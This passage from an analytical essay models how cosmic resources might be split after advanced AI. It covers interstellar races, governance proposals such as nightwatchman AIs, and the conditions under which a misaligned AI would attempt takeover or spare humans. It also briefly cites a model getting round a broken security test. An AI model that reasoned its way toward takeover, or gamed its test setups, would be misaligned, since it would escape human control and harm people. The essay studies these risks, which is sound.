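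Speed matters even more for reaching other galaxies. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at 0.999 times the speed of light could leave nearly 23,000 years after one travelling at 0.99 and still arrive first. The slower probe would never reach the far edge of the reachable universe, and the extra speed lets the faster one reach an additional 2.7% or so of the total volume.

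This changes if both sides have reached the highest speed that physics and interstellar dust allow. The gap between them then never closes, so even a one-day head start puts one side first everywhere. Which case applies depends on how long engines keep improving after the first launch, which nobody knows.

Arriving first in a galaxy also doesn't guarantee control of most of it. Suppose a single probe reaches the middle of a galaxy 50,000 light-years in radius, and its descendants spread outward. A rival fleet, with one probe aimed at each star, arrives everywhere 10,000 years later. Even at the speed of light, the first probe's descendants can by then have covered at most a fifth of the radius, or 4% of the disc's area. They hold more than 4% of the stars, because stars are denser near the centre, but the rival fleet still gets most of the galaxy.

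### What racing uses up

Near the speed of light, small increases in speed take a lot of energy. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light has about 3.5 times the kinetic energy of the same probe at 99%, and each further nine multiplies the energy by roughly three. A civilisation with no rivals has little reason to use that much energy to arrive slightly sooner. Two rivals might both use it to try to arrive first, and end up with the same stars they would have had if both had travelled at the lower speed.

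Economists who study first possession have identified a second kind of waste, claiming a resource too early. Settlers under the US homestead laws got free land if they came and farmed it, so it could be worth arriving before farming was profitable. Dean Lueck analysed such races in 1995, and a simple version of his analysis applies to stars. Suppose the yearly income from a star grows at rate $g$, claimants discount the future at a higher rate $r$, and a claim costs $C$. An owner with a secure reservation would wait to claim the star until the income reached $rC$ a year, but rivals without reservations would claim it as soon as they could break even, when the income was only $(r-g)C$.

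With $r = 5\%$, $g = 3\%$ and $C = 100$, the owner waits until the star's income reaches 5 a year, then gains 150 after costs. The rivals set out when the income is only 2 a year, about 31 years too soon. At that point the star's whole future income is worth exactly the 100 they spend, so the winner gains nothing.

Much less is wasted if one claimant is far ahead. Suppose it can make the claim for 50 while everyone else still needs 100. It only has to move just before the others would, which nets it 50, compared with the 51.7 it could have had by waiting for its ideal moment. Racing therefore wastes most when the rivals are evenly matched. A single AI that had already taken over would waste very little, while several AIs of similar strength might waste a great deal, so the kind of takeover affects how much is left to divide as well as how it is divided.

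In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled interstellar settlement as a race. His settlers hop from one patch of resources to the next, stay for a while, and launch "seeds" further out. They may have any values, but those at the frontier later on must descend from settlers who moved on quickly and sent many seeds, so selection alone predicts how the frontier behaves. Settlers who stop to use a star well, or to save it for later, fall behind the frontier, and Carlsmith's locusts are an extreme case of the settlers who stay at it.

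Forethought calls the size of the waste from racing "pretty unclear", because nobody knows whether a settler could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to use it for launches. A rough calculation suggests that speed alone is not the main problem. In a representative case, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes to every reachable galaxy need about six hours of the Sun's output. An ideal rocket that must also brake at the far end needs around 1,200 times as much energy at 0.99999 of light speed as at 0.99. That would turn six hours into about ten months, a tiny fraction of the billions of years the Sun will shine. In Armstrong and Sandberg's most pessimistic case, however, the launches take eleven thousand years of sunlight, and the same factor would be ruinous. Racing would consume most of the pool only if settlers burned a large part of every star they reached, launched vastly more probes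 than they needed, or fought.

### What delay costs

Christiano's claim that decades of delay barely change the total is consistent with Ord's figure. If the reachable universe loses one part in 5 billion a year, a 30-year delay loses six billionths of it, or about 120 of its 20 billion galaxies. Stars also burn fuel while nobody uses their light. The Sun burns about one part in ten billion of its lifetime supply each year, which adds roughly three billionths to the loss over 30 years.

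Waiting can even be worthwhile. A civilisation alone in the universe that could raise its speed from 0.99 to 0.999 times the speed of light by doing more research would gain about 2.7% of the total volume. At Ord's rate, that gain would justify waiting about 130 million years.

These figures apply to the whole pool, not to one claimant's share when the others keep going. If humans hold back for 30 years and an AI with equally fast probes does not, the pool stays the same size to within a few billionths, but the AI reaches every star first. Each side can know that waiting is harmless if everyone waits and still have a strong reason to leave first. Nearly every proposal for governing space is meant to remove that reason.

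### Whether first claims last

Claiming a resource first matters only if the claimant can keep it. If attackers have the advantage, a claim lasts until someone stronger arrives, so final shares depend on strength, as in the models of force. If defenders have the advantage, early claims become permanent, which also makes it more worthwhile to race for them.

Stone thinks defence wins between developed star systems. Stone estimates that a defender using a fifth of its star's output, or perhaps as little as a twentieth, can hold off an attacker using the entire output of an equal star. The defender has its energy and materials close by, can surround itself with debris that absorbs the first shots and gives warning, and can rebuild what it loses. An attacker 100 light-years away aims at what it saw a century ago and waits another century to learn whether it hit. It then has to occupy the system,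 possibly while fighting ships that were waiting outside.

Stone guesses that a new arrival needs about 20 years to build a basic swarm, and expects attackers to have the advantage until then. A follower whose equally fast probes left ten years later would arrive before the swarm was built, so a ten-year head start might be worth much less than the overtaking formula suggests, even close to home.

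A five-to-one defensive advantage would let a star hold off an equal neighbour, but six such stars acting together could overpower it. The energy required probably wouldn't deter a patient attacker either. If a conquest took the full output of five stars for 100 years, the captured star would produce that much energy in 500 years and go on shining for billions more. For first claims to be safe from a large empire, defence would have to be nearly unbreakable, or the defender would have to be able to make the star useless to the attacker. There is no direct evidence on either possibility, because the weapons involved don't exist.

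### Agreements made in advance

The most modest proposal is to slow everyone down by restricting grabs of resources beyond Earth. Forethought suggests this could be done through outright bans, a requirement of multilateral approval, or norms. The rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of AI improving AI) or a space economy worth 1% of Earth's. Forethought also proposes small additions to space laws that states are already passing, such as a clause that allows travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement or for verified scientific purposes. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone in government expects it to matter within 30 years.

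Forethought wants rules governing space to expire unless states renew them, arguing that nobody yet knows how space should be used. Its model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started five years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped bring in countries other than the United States.

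The United States, the leading space power, is currently far from offering restraint. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports a declaration of 3 November that asserts the right of Americans to develop and settle the solar system under US law. The declaration contains no new funding, programmes or instructions to agencies.

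80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, doubts that long delays are feasible, because they may need more international agreement than companies and rival militaries will give. It considers settling the rules ahead of time more promising, including how to allocate property and which weapons to restrict. If the allocation is made early enough, people won't yet know whether they will be ahead, so they will have less reason to object to fair terms.

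The space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes furthest in this direction. The scenario as a whole is a recommendation, but it lists the space plan under "Speculative Analysis". In its epilogue, people receive tradable claims to space. The supplement considers making them wait before they sell, and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. At Ord's rate of loss, holding back most of the pool would lose almost nothing. Colonies would also have to obey rules against slavery and torture, though the supplement concedes that defining these precisely might take advanced AI a good deal of thought.

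The main objection to tradable claims is that they would make one decade's inequality permanent. The critic who would ban all sales of these claims argues that this inequality would affect how long people could live, because a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. The critic also worries that if people expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets now and to oppose safety measures that would delay their gains. The supplement makes a similar point about dividing space by bargaining power.

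According to the critic, the authors consider the inequality tolerable, since even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards, and think large-scale redistribution is politically infeasible. The critic agrees that it is infeasible, so both of the critic's alternatives (the ban on sales, and leaving most of space unallocated) avoid taking anything from anyone. One commenter is more hopeful about redistribution, because people now defend inequality as a reward for work, and that defence would fail once nobody worked.

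Another reply is that the concentration might not happen. A reader of the scenario doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy more than a minority of the claims. The arithmetic supports this only weakly. If the world's wealth is \$500 trillion, buyers who spent all of it could pay 8 billion people \$62,500 each, and many would refuse to sell a couple of galaxies for that. But if poor people sold for \$1,000, as Russians sold their vouchers cheaply, \$8 trillion would buy every claim at that price. A waiting period would help if people grew rich during it, because they would have less need to sell.

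### A guard on every probe

All of these allocations need enforcement. If settlers seize a galaxy that belongs to someone else, the neighbours may not hear of it for millions of years, and each would rather leave the punishment to others. *AI 2040*'s supplement briefly mentions that every probe might carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing others' property. Forethought has developed this idea into a proposal named after Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a state that only protects people and property.

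Each nightwatchman would stay strong enough to overrule anyone in its colony. It would watch large industrial sites and the building of new AIs, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. It could enforce a speed limit or a cap on launches to prevent a wasteful race. It would also block attempts to destroy the universe or create vast suffering. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. They could also ask it to enforce contracts with distant partners, since neither side would have another way to check that the other had kept its word.

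The argument for guarding every system is that even rare failures add up across many systems. If one star system in a million would eventually do something catastrophic, a civilisation with a billion systems should expect a thousand catastrophes. The rule also has to be in force before the first probe leaves, because nothing can catch an unguarded probe with a one-year head start at 0.99 of light speed until it has travelled 99 light-years. By then, its descendants may hold hundreds of fortified stars.

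Forethought acknowledges that the plan would involve extensive surveillance, that a bad code of rules could become permanent, and that a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen would put every colony at risk at once. Using different designs spreads that last risk but makes it more likely that at least one design fails. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using one design everywhere carries a 1% chance of losing everything, while using a hundred carries a 63% chance of losing at least one region. A single rogue region could destroy everything if it were able to trigger the end of the universe. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan unless people could prove that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

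### When the AI is not a party to the agreement

All these proposals assume that whoever can break the rules has some reason to follow them, but an AI that has taken over may have no such reason.

A ban on building in space would do little to hold back an AI that later takes over. The AI would have to start small because there would be no space industry to seize. If it starts with a millionth of the equipment it could otherwise have captured, and that equipment doubles every year, it catches up in about 20 years. It loses four billionths of the pool through this delay, and no rival is left to take advantage of it. In the toy world, A (the misaligned AI) still gets all 99 unclaimed units. The ban can only help before the takeover, by keeping B (the small group that controls AI companies) from using the Sun to dominate C (everyone else) and by making any construction in space a warning that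 someone has broken the rules.

A register of claims wouldn't bind A either, but it could matter if A chooses to leave something. Suppose A cares a little about humans, or bargains with them, and hands over 9.9 units. A or the humans must then decide who gets them. An equal allocation that everyone had already accepted would be an obvious answer, and most of the 9.9 units would go to C. Without one, B might take them all. The register would change how the units are divided among humans but not how many humans get in total.

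The nightwatchmen are the only one of these protections that could physically resist an AI, and they are AIs themselves. If A takes over before they are built, A designs them and uses them to make its own rule permanent in every colony. If developers train them by the methods that produced A, they may share its goals. But if trustworthy nightwatchmen had left ten years before the takeover at 0.99 of light speed, nothing A launched could catch them within 990 light-years. They could fortify the stars they reached, and humans would keep those stars if defence is strong enough. This favours launching early, which conflicts with Forethought's advice to wait until people have thought the rules through and understand the dangers. Waiting makes the nightwatchmen more likely to be trustworthy, but if A takes over during the wait, every human claim will still be within its reach from Earth.

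## What a share is worth to the one who holds it

In one of the earlier examples, A (the misaligned AI) left human property alone, claimed 90% of the unclaimed units and ended with 89.11 of the 100 units, leaving humans with 10.89. If value is proportional to resources, humans have lost 89% of the total value, but someone who thinks the first few units provide most of the value might put the loss at about 11%.

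### Two value functions

Let $s$ be a claimant's share of the pool and $v(s)$ what that share is worth to the claimant, compared with having everything. On a linear function, $v(s) = s$, so twice the resources are always worth twice as much. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a goal of this kind, which makes it insatiable. A satiable goal gains little or nothing from resources beyond some amount. A function that comes close to this is

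$$v(s) = \frac{\ln(1 + 10^9 s)}{\ln(1 + 10^9)}.$$

Both functions assign 0 to holding nothing and 1 to holding the whole pool, but they differ enormously for the shares in between. The galaxy counts below use Ord's estimate of 20 billion.

| Share | Galaxies | Value, linear | Value, diminishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 20 | 0.0000001% | 3% |
| One millionth | 20,000 | 0.0001% | 33% |
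| One thousandth | 20 million | 0.1% | 67% |
| One tenth | 2 billion | 10% | 89% |
| One half | 10 billion | 50% | 97% |

The constant $10^9$ is arbitrary, and it strongly affects the results. It sets the point at which extra resources start to lose their value, here about 20 galaxies. Below that point the diminishing function is nearly linear, so it values the solar system, one star out of $10^{22}$, at only about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. Someone who mainly wants a long, comfortable life on Earth needs far less than 20 galaxies. Replacing $10^9$ with $10^{30}$ raises the value of a single star to 27%.

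Health, safety, comfort and company are plausibly satiable, and a one-millionth share is more than enough for all of them, since it contains over a million stars for every person alive. Other selfish goals, such as living as long as physics allows, are closer to linear in resources. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that a person who wants to be richer than everyone else stops caring about money once they are the richest, but if many people want this, their combined demand has no limit.

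Moral goals can also have either linear or diminishing returns to resources. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is roughly linear because twice as many galaxies can support about twice as many happy lives. Common-sense morality seems closer to diminishing returns. A hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth sounds like most of what anyone could hope for, and few people would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better.

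The same person can have both kinds of goal. Suppose someone's utility is $\ln x + ky$, where $x$ is what they spend on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on a moral cause. They spend on themselves until $1/x = k$. If $k$ is one millionth, they spend the first million units on themselves and the rest on the cause. At today's incomes this person would look entirely selfish, but with a billion units they would give away 99.9%. Forethought uses similar reasoning to argue that most resources in a very rich future will go towards linear goals. It warns that these goals may not be good ones. For example, people might build endless temples to a favoured god.

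### When a takeover is worth attempting

Suppose humans offer an AI a share $a$ if it stays peaceful. It could instead attempt a takeover, which gives it the whole pool with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The attempt is worth $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$, so the AI prefers it when

$$p > v(a).$$

The last two columns of the table therefore also show the chance of success above which an AI attempts a takeover. For an AI offered a one-millionth share, that chance is one in a million with the linear function and one in three with the diminishing function.

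This comparison leaves out most of what would go into a real decision. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith lists five factors: how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover ($N$), how much it values having taken over ($A$), how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way ($I$), how much it dislikes a failed attempt ($F$), and its chance of success. Put into one simple formula, they make an attempt worthwhile when

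$$p > \frac{N + F}{A - I + F}.$$

The bare comparison sets $A = 1$ and $I = F = 0$. If a failed attempt is half as bad as success is good ($F = 0.5$), the threshold rises from 33% to 56% for the diminishing function and from one in a million to one in three for the linear function. When the peaceful offer is tiny, a linear AI's decision depends almost entirely on how bad failure would be for it.

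Carlsmith also points out that an AI may need allies with different values, which reduces what it can expect to gain. If success gives it only a thousandth of the pool, the linear threshold rises to one in a thousand and the diminishing-returns threshold to a half.

An AI's patience matters too, because in Saklakov's model only a sufficiently patient AI confronts humans. Most of the pool takes billions of years to reach, and even a nearby galaxy such as Andromeda takes at least 2.5 million. An AI that discounts the future by one part in a million a year would value Andromeda at about 8% of a galaxy it could have now. At one part in ten thousand a year, Andromeda would be worth almost nothing to it. Carlsmith argues that companies mostly want AIs for tasks that last months or years, so he considers it a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk that they often assume AIs will care about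 the whole future.

The comparison also assumes that humans will keep their promise and that the AI cannot postpone its attempt. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will keep their promise, the offer is worth half as much to it and the threshold halves. If it expects to be stronger next year, it may wait even though an attempt today would be worth more to it than the offer.

### Satiable goals as a safety measure

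If a satiable AI would stay peaceful for a much smaller share of resources, developers might try to build one. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would take \$40 for certain over an even chance of \$100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth \$50 on average.

An AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would need to be offered more than half of it to stay peaceful. Forethought, which published the proposal, sees three problems with offering that much. Over half of everything would go to paperclips, the AI might use its share to seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer. A sufficiently risk-averse AI might cooperate for very little. Forethought suggests that around ten cents a day could be enough, though it gives practical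 and moral reasons for paying more.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related suggestion for unintended goals that an AI already has. If a goal takes few resources to satisfy, developers could satisfy it as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Suppose 90% of what an AI wants is a high score on its tests, and the rest is an open-ended wish for resources. If developers withhold the scores, the AI has almost nothing to lose and might attempt a takeover even with a slim chance of success. If they grant the scores, a takeover can add only the last 10% and risks the other 90%, so the AI needs a better than 90% chance of success.

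Neither proposal helps once an AI is nearly certain to win. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. Its goal is satiable, but even the smallest gain makes a takeover worthwhile if there is no risk or other downside. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worries that risk aversion would also remove warning shots, because AIs would wait to rebel until nobody could stop them. The reply is that a paid AI could give the warning itself, by showing evidence that it or other AIs are misaligned.

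It is also unclear whether training would produce the right kind of caution. Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, so the caution has to generalize to astronomical stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* studies this in Qwen3-8B, a small language model whose choices are at best weak evidence about a system that could seize the world. An AI that runs a large company also has to take some risks with resources to be useful.

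Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, doubts that AIs will stay satiable. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he argues that companies will keep training AIs on harder problems, which rewards persistence. For example, in one security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start, and it found a way to start the program and read out the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, if that were the easiest way to do its work, and that an AI whose goals have a hundred parts will want every star if just one of those parts is open-ended.

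That last argument is better evidence of what an AI would do after winning than of whether it would gamble on winning. The linear part of an AI's values determines what happens to the galaxies only if the AI gets them. If 99% of its value follows the diminishing function and 1% is linear, its threshold for rejecting a one-millionth share is still about 33%.

### Whether an AI would leave humans anything

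After an AI takeover, what humans keep depends on what the AI wants. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that didn't care about humans at all would kill them. Plants and animals contain energy it could use. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth, even if the AI wanted nothing on it. Humans might also build a second superintelligence, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever.

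Christiano replies in the comments that the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing humans. He guesses the loss at between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Most of that loss would come from delay, because the AI would have to industrialise without making the Earth uninhabitable, and he expects this to take closer to an extra month than an extra year. At Ord's rate, about a third of a galaxy passes out of reach in a month, or two parts in a hundred billion of the pool, which is within Christiano's range. A trillionth of humanity's income is only about \$100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes most of them hardly care about.

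Yudkowsky answers that the small size of a share doesn't give its holder a reason to give it up. The Earth receives about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's \$170 billion fortune is \$77, and Arnault doesn't give \$77 to everyone who wants it. He would trade \$77 for a biscuit only if he couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. An AI could probably get more from using the sunlight itself than from anything humans could offer in exchange.

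Christiano argues that an AI would need only a trace of concern for people to spare them, because doing so would use so few of its resources, and that nobody has good grounds for confidence that an AI would lack that concern. His reasons are that minds seem to form their preferences messily and that humans care a little about many creatures that can do nothing for them. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He finds it fairly likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but it might then replace them with a version it liked better, just as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

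"A little" is ambiguous here, because a tiny fraction of the pool is still a vast amount. Suppose a linear AI values human survival at a fraction $w$ of the value of the whole pool. It spares humans if $w$ is greater than the fraction it would give up by doing so, about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. That is a third of a galaxy, or roughly a hundred billion stars, so an AI that valued living humans as much as a thousand stars' worth of paperclips would still kill them.

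A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, illustrates this objection with fruit. Someone who values a peach at \$5 and an apple at five cents eats only peaches, rather than eating apples 1% of the time. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He thinks people often care this way, since even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter finds this natural for humans but not for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Diminishing returns would help humans less than one might expect. For an AI that has everything and follows the diminishing function above, the lost third of a galaxy matters about a twentieth as much, so $w$ still has to be above $10^{-12}$.

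An AI's concern for humans can also fail to protect them for reasons unrelated to the size of the pool. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of mass death is conflict between AIs, because a delay of a few days that makes no difference to AIs as a whole could make one of them lose the war. An AI might also kill people to make its takeover succeed, or because it is too impatient to accept a delay. But Christiano and Greenblatt both accept that outsiders, such as aliens, might pay an AI to keep humans alive.

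Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

Soares doesn't rule out a small human future, perhaps on an asteroid converted into a computer. He hasn't studied the question much because he cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. Another participant objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about distant galaxies, so a writer who says that everyone will die should be sure of it. Soares suspects that most people would change their minds on reflection. The two value functions differ in the same way, since survival accounts for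 nearly all the value under one and almost none under the other. Humans whom an AI keeps alive might also control no resources, in which case their share is zero even though they benefit from part of the pool.

### Are futures either worthless or near-best?

If value is linear and AI-held resources are worthless, it can seem that humanity either gets or loses nearly everything. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule rests on a similar view. It tells people who want to do the most good to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a drastic, permanent loss of potential. Forethought calls the assumption that would justify this rule Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or close to some very high value, whatever anyone does.

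To test the rule, let $P$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action $x$ changes expected value, compared with a baseline $b$ of doing nothing, by

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving futures in which no catastrophe happens. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later society 5% worse. With $K_b = 1$, the first term is $+0.01$ and the second is $-0.05$. Maxipok implies choosing the world government even though it does five times as much harm as good. The second term could never be large under Dichotomy, because no action could make surviving societies 5% worse.

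*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three arguments for Dichotomy. One is that any decent society will eventually work out what is best and do it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it in case the knowledge changed their mind.

Another possibility is that value has a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to reach. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, as a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If good futures stop at the value of one happy solar system and bad ones can fill $10^{22}$ solar systems with suffering, even a tiny risk of the worst outcome would make human survival bad on average. The values of futures would also vary widely below zero instead of clustering at two points.

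The third argument is that the best use of resources is so good that every other use is worth almost nothing by comparison. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show that the likely ones are, just as car companies produce cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts makes one. The argument depends on how the likely uses compare with the best one, and the evidence conflicts. Some people report moments of joy they would trade years of life for, which suggests the best use could be far better than the rest. But the senses tend to respond to stronger stimuli with smaller and smaller increases in feeling, which suggests a smaller gap. Forethought takes no position on which is right.

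Its more general objection is that different groups may divide the resources. If the best use is a thousand times better than every other, and groups that pursue it hold 30% of the pool, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Whether futures fall into two clusters therefore depends partly on the distribution model. In the jungle economy, the strongest claimant takes everything, and the future is as good as that claimant's values. Models of persistent shares, bargaining and first claims can produce something in between. Under these models, a small change in who holds what at the time of space settlement can matter for billions of years, even without causing or preventing a catastrophe.

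Trade between groups with different values complicates this further. Suppose a group with the linear function and a group with the diminishing one each have a 50% chance of winning the whole pool. Each expects a value of 0.5. If they instead agree that the first gets 99% and the second 1%, their values are 0.99 and 0.78. A future can therefore be near-best by one group's standard and good by the other's, and the agreement removes each group's 50% chance of getting nothing.

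Two linear groups that want different things have less to gain from trading with each other. However they divide the resources, their values add up to 1, unless some use serves both. If one arrangement of matter were 90% as good as the best by each group's standard, both could get 0.9 instead of the 0.5 they would get from an equal split. Trade can therefore move middling futures closer to the top, which restores part of the clustering that dividing resources removed. Bargaining can also make futures worse, because a group can gain by threatening to create what another group hates. For anyone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs, the value of a division depends on both the size of their own share and what others do with theirs.

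### Whether the AI's share counts for nothing

The loss of 89% at the start of this section assumes that what A does with its 89.11 units has no value. Let $e_H$ and $e_A$ be the moral value that humans and the AI produce per unit of resources, where 1 is the best possible. If shares add up linearly, the future is worth

$$V = s_H e_H + s_A e_A.$$

If humans use their 10.89 units perfectly and A's units produce nothing of value, the total is 11% of the maximum. If each of A's units produces a tenth of the value of a perfectly used one, the total rises to 20%. If each instead does that much harm, because the AI's factories contain minds that suffer, the total falls to 2%. Humans might also use resources badly. If $e_H$ and $e_A$ are both 0.1, the total is 10% however the units are divided, so a takeover loses no value on this measure.

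$e_A$ depends on the theory of value. If only conscious experience matters, a galaxy of paperclips made by unconscious machines is worth nothing, but one full of contented digital minds could be worth a great deal. If satisfied preferences matter, the paperclip maker's satisfaction counts for something, but it is unclear how much because there is no agreed way to compare one vast mind's satisfaction with that of a trillion small ones. If beauty or knowledge has value in itself, an AI that cares about neither might still produce some of that value.

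Some people go further and regard advanced AIs as heirs who deserve to control the future as much as human children do. Critics answer that the same reasoning would justify surrendering to any conqueror, who would approve of the result. The comparison with children also assumes that the heirs will be capable of good lives, which is the point in dispute. As in the argument about car parts, most conceivable AI goals may be worthless, but developers don't pick goals at random, and nobody knows how much of what people value would survive in a system whose training went wrong.

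Human claimants need the same scrutiny. Forethought tentatively claims that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover, which means that $e_A$ might be higher than the value per unit that B, the small group that controls AI companies, would produce. Someone who accepts this might prefer A to beat B but still want C, everyone else, to hold as much as possible. Even a high $e_A$ wouldn't excuse the takeover if A killed or robbed people to get its share, because the formula covers only what happens to the resources afterwards.

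## One takeover scenario under each model

In the toy world, the starting facts stay the same and only the rule for dividing resources changes. A, the misaligned AI, owns 0.01 units. B, the small group that controls AI companies, owns 0.09, and C, everyone else, owns 0.90. Nobody owns the other 99 units. The shares below are rounded.

| Rule | Assumptions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Claimants get the unclaimed units in proportion to what they own today | 1% | 9% | 90% |
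| Growth | Wealth grows at 20% (A), 10% (B) and 5% (C) a year, compounded continuously, for 50 years. Claimants then get the unclaimed units in proportion to their wealth | 90% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Contest, $m = 1$ | All 100 units are at stake. Each unit a claimant owns is 200 (A), 10 (B) or 1 (C) times as effective. The three fight separately and destroy nothing | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Contest, $m = 3$ | The same, but an advantage in strength is more decisive | 85% | 8% | 8% |
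| Bargaining | If talks fail, the three fight the $m = 1$ contest and destroy 20 units. An agreement saves those units, and they split them equally | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| First possession | Claimants keep what they own. A claims 70% of the unclaimed units, B 29% and C 1%, and the claims last | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| Equal division | Claimants keep what they own. Every living person gets an equal part of the unclaimed units, A gets none, and someone enforces this | 0.01% | 0.09% | 99.9% |

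All the growth rates, strengths and claims are invented, so the table can't be used to judge which outcome is likely. It does show that, starting from the same ownership today, A can end up with as little as a ten-thousandth of the pool or as much as nine tenths.

B and C tie in the contests only because B has a tenth of C's wealth and uses it ten times as effectively. Bargaining gives nearly the same shares as the $m = 1$ contest because the sides would fight if bargaining failed. A accepts 49 units because a war would leave it with 42 on average.

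The last row assumes that most of the problem is already solved, because an equal division needs either an enforcer that A cannot overrule or an A that chooses to comply. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys ways to share the gains from advanced AI, and states that its whole policy analysis applies only if humanity avoids an AI takeover. Otherwise, a capable AI could ignore human property rights and set people's incomes at any level, possibly zero.

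### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

Each row here changes one assumption in the first table and leaves the rest alone.

| Rule | Change | A | B | C | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | A already controls half of C's wealth | 46% | 9% | 45% | A goes from last to first |
| Fixed shares | C devotes only 5% of its wealth to the long run | 7% | 62% | 31% | B passes C |
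| Growth | 20 years instead of 50 | 15% | 18% | 67% | Complete reversal |
| Growth | A grows at 12% a year instead of 20% | 14% | 47% | 39% | A goes from first to last |
| Contest, $m = 3$ | A's units are 80 times as effective, not 200 | 26% | 37% | 37% | A goes from first to last |
| Contest, $m = 3$ | A is really 1,000 equal AIs that fight one another too | 0% | 50% | 50% | A goes from first to last |
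| First possession | B gets to space before A, and they swap claims | 29% | 69% | 2% | B passes A |
| Equal division | C sells 70% of its claims to B for a token price | 0% | 69% | 31% | B passes C |

The growth model is the hardest to check against experience. A overtakes B after 22 years and C after 30, and B overtakes C after 46. The growth rates that put A far ahead by year 50 are already in place in year 20, but at that point C holds two thirds of all wealth and A is in last place, so an observer might reasonably conclude that human ownership was safe.

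Some assumptions affect the size of the shares but not their order. The exponent $m$, for example, determines whether the strongest claimant gets 53% or 85%. Making the unclaimed part of the pool realistically large changes the first-possession row to exactly 70%, 29% and 1%, and leaves the fixed-share, growth and contest rows unchanged.

As the example of the 1,000 AIs shows, the number of claimants is itself an assumption. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on how economists model advanced AI, makes this point about models of competition in general. The number of claimants, whether AI or human, matters at $m = 3$ but not at $m = 1$. Treating "everyone else" as a single claimant therefore favors C in the original $m = 3$ contest. If C is instead nine groups of equal strength that don't cooperate, its share falls from 8% to 0.1%.

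### If B controls A

Now suppose A obeys B, so the takeover is a human one. At a minimum, B adds A's resources and strength to its own. B might also apply A's methods to everything it already owned, so that those resources would grow as fast as A's wealth and be as effective in a fight. The table shows C's share in each case.

| Rule | A is independent | B controls A | B also uses A's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
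| Fixed shares | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Growth | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Contest, $m = 1$ | 24% | 24% | 4% |
| Contest, $m = 3$ | 8% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Bargaining | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| First possession | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Equal division | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If we only compared humans with AI, every row of the last two columns would count as a total human victory. But C is better off than when A was independent only in the bargaining row, where its share rises from 26% to 29% because two parties, not three, now split the savings from peace. Under growth and in the contests, C can be much worse off.

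Mohseni's bargaining model still applies if AI remains a tool. The second party is then whoever controls the AI, and the alignment parameter measures how much those people care about everyone else.

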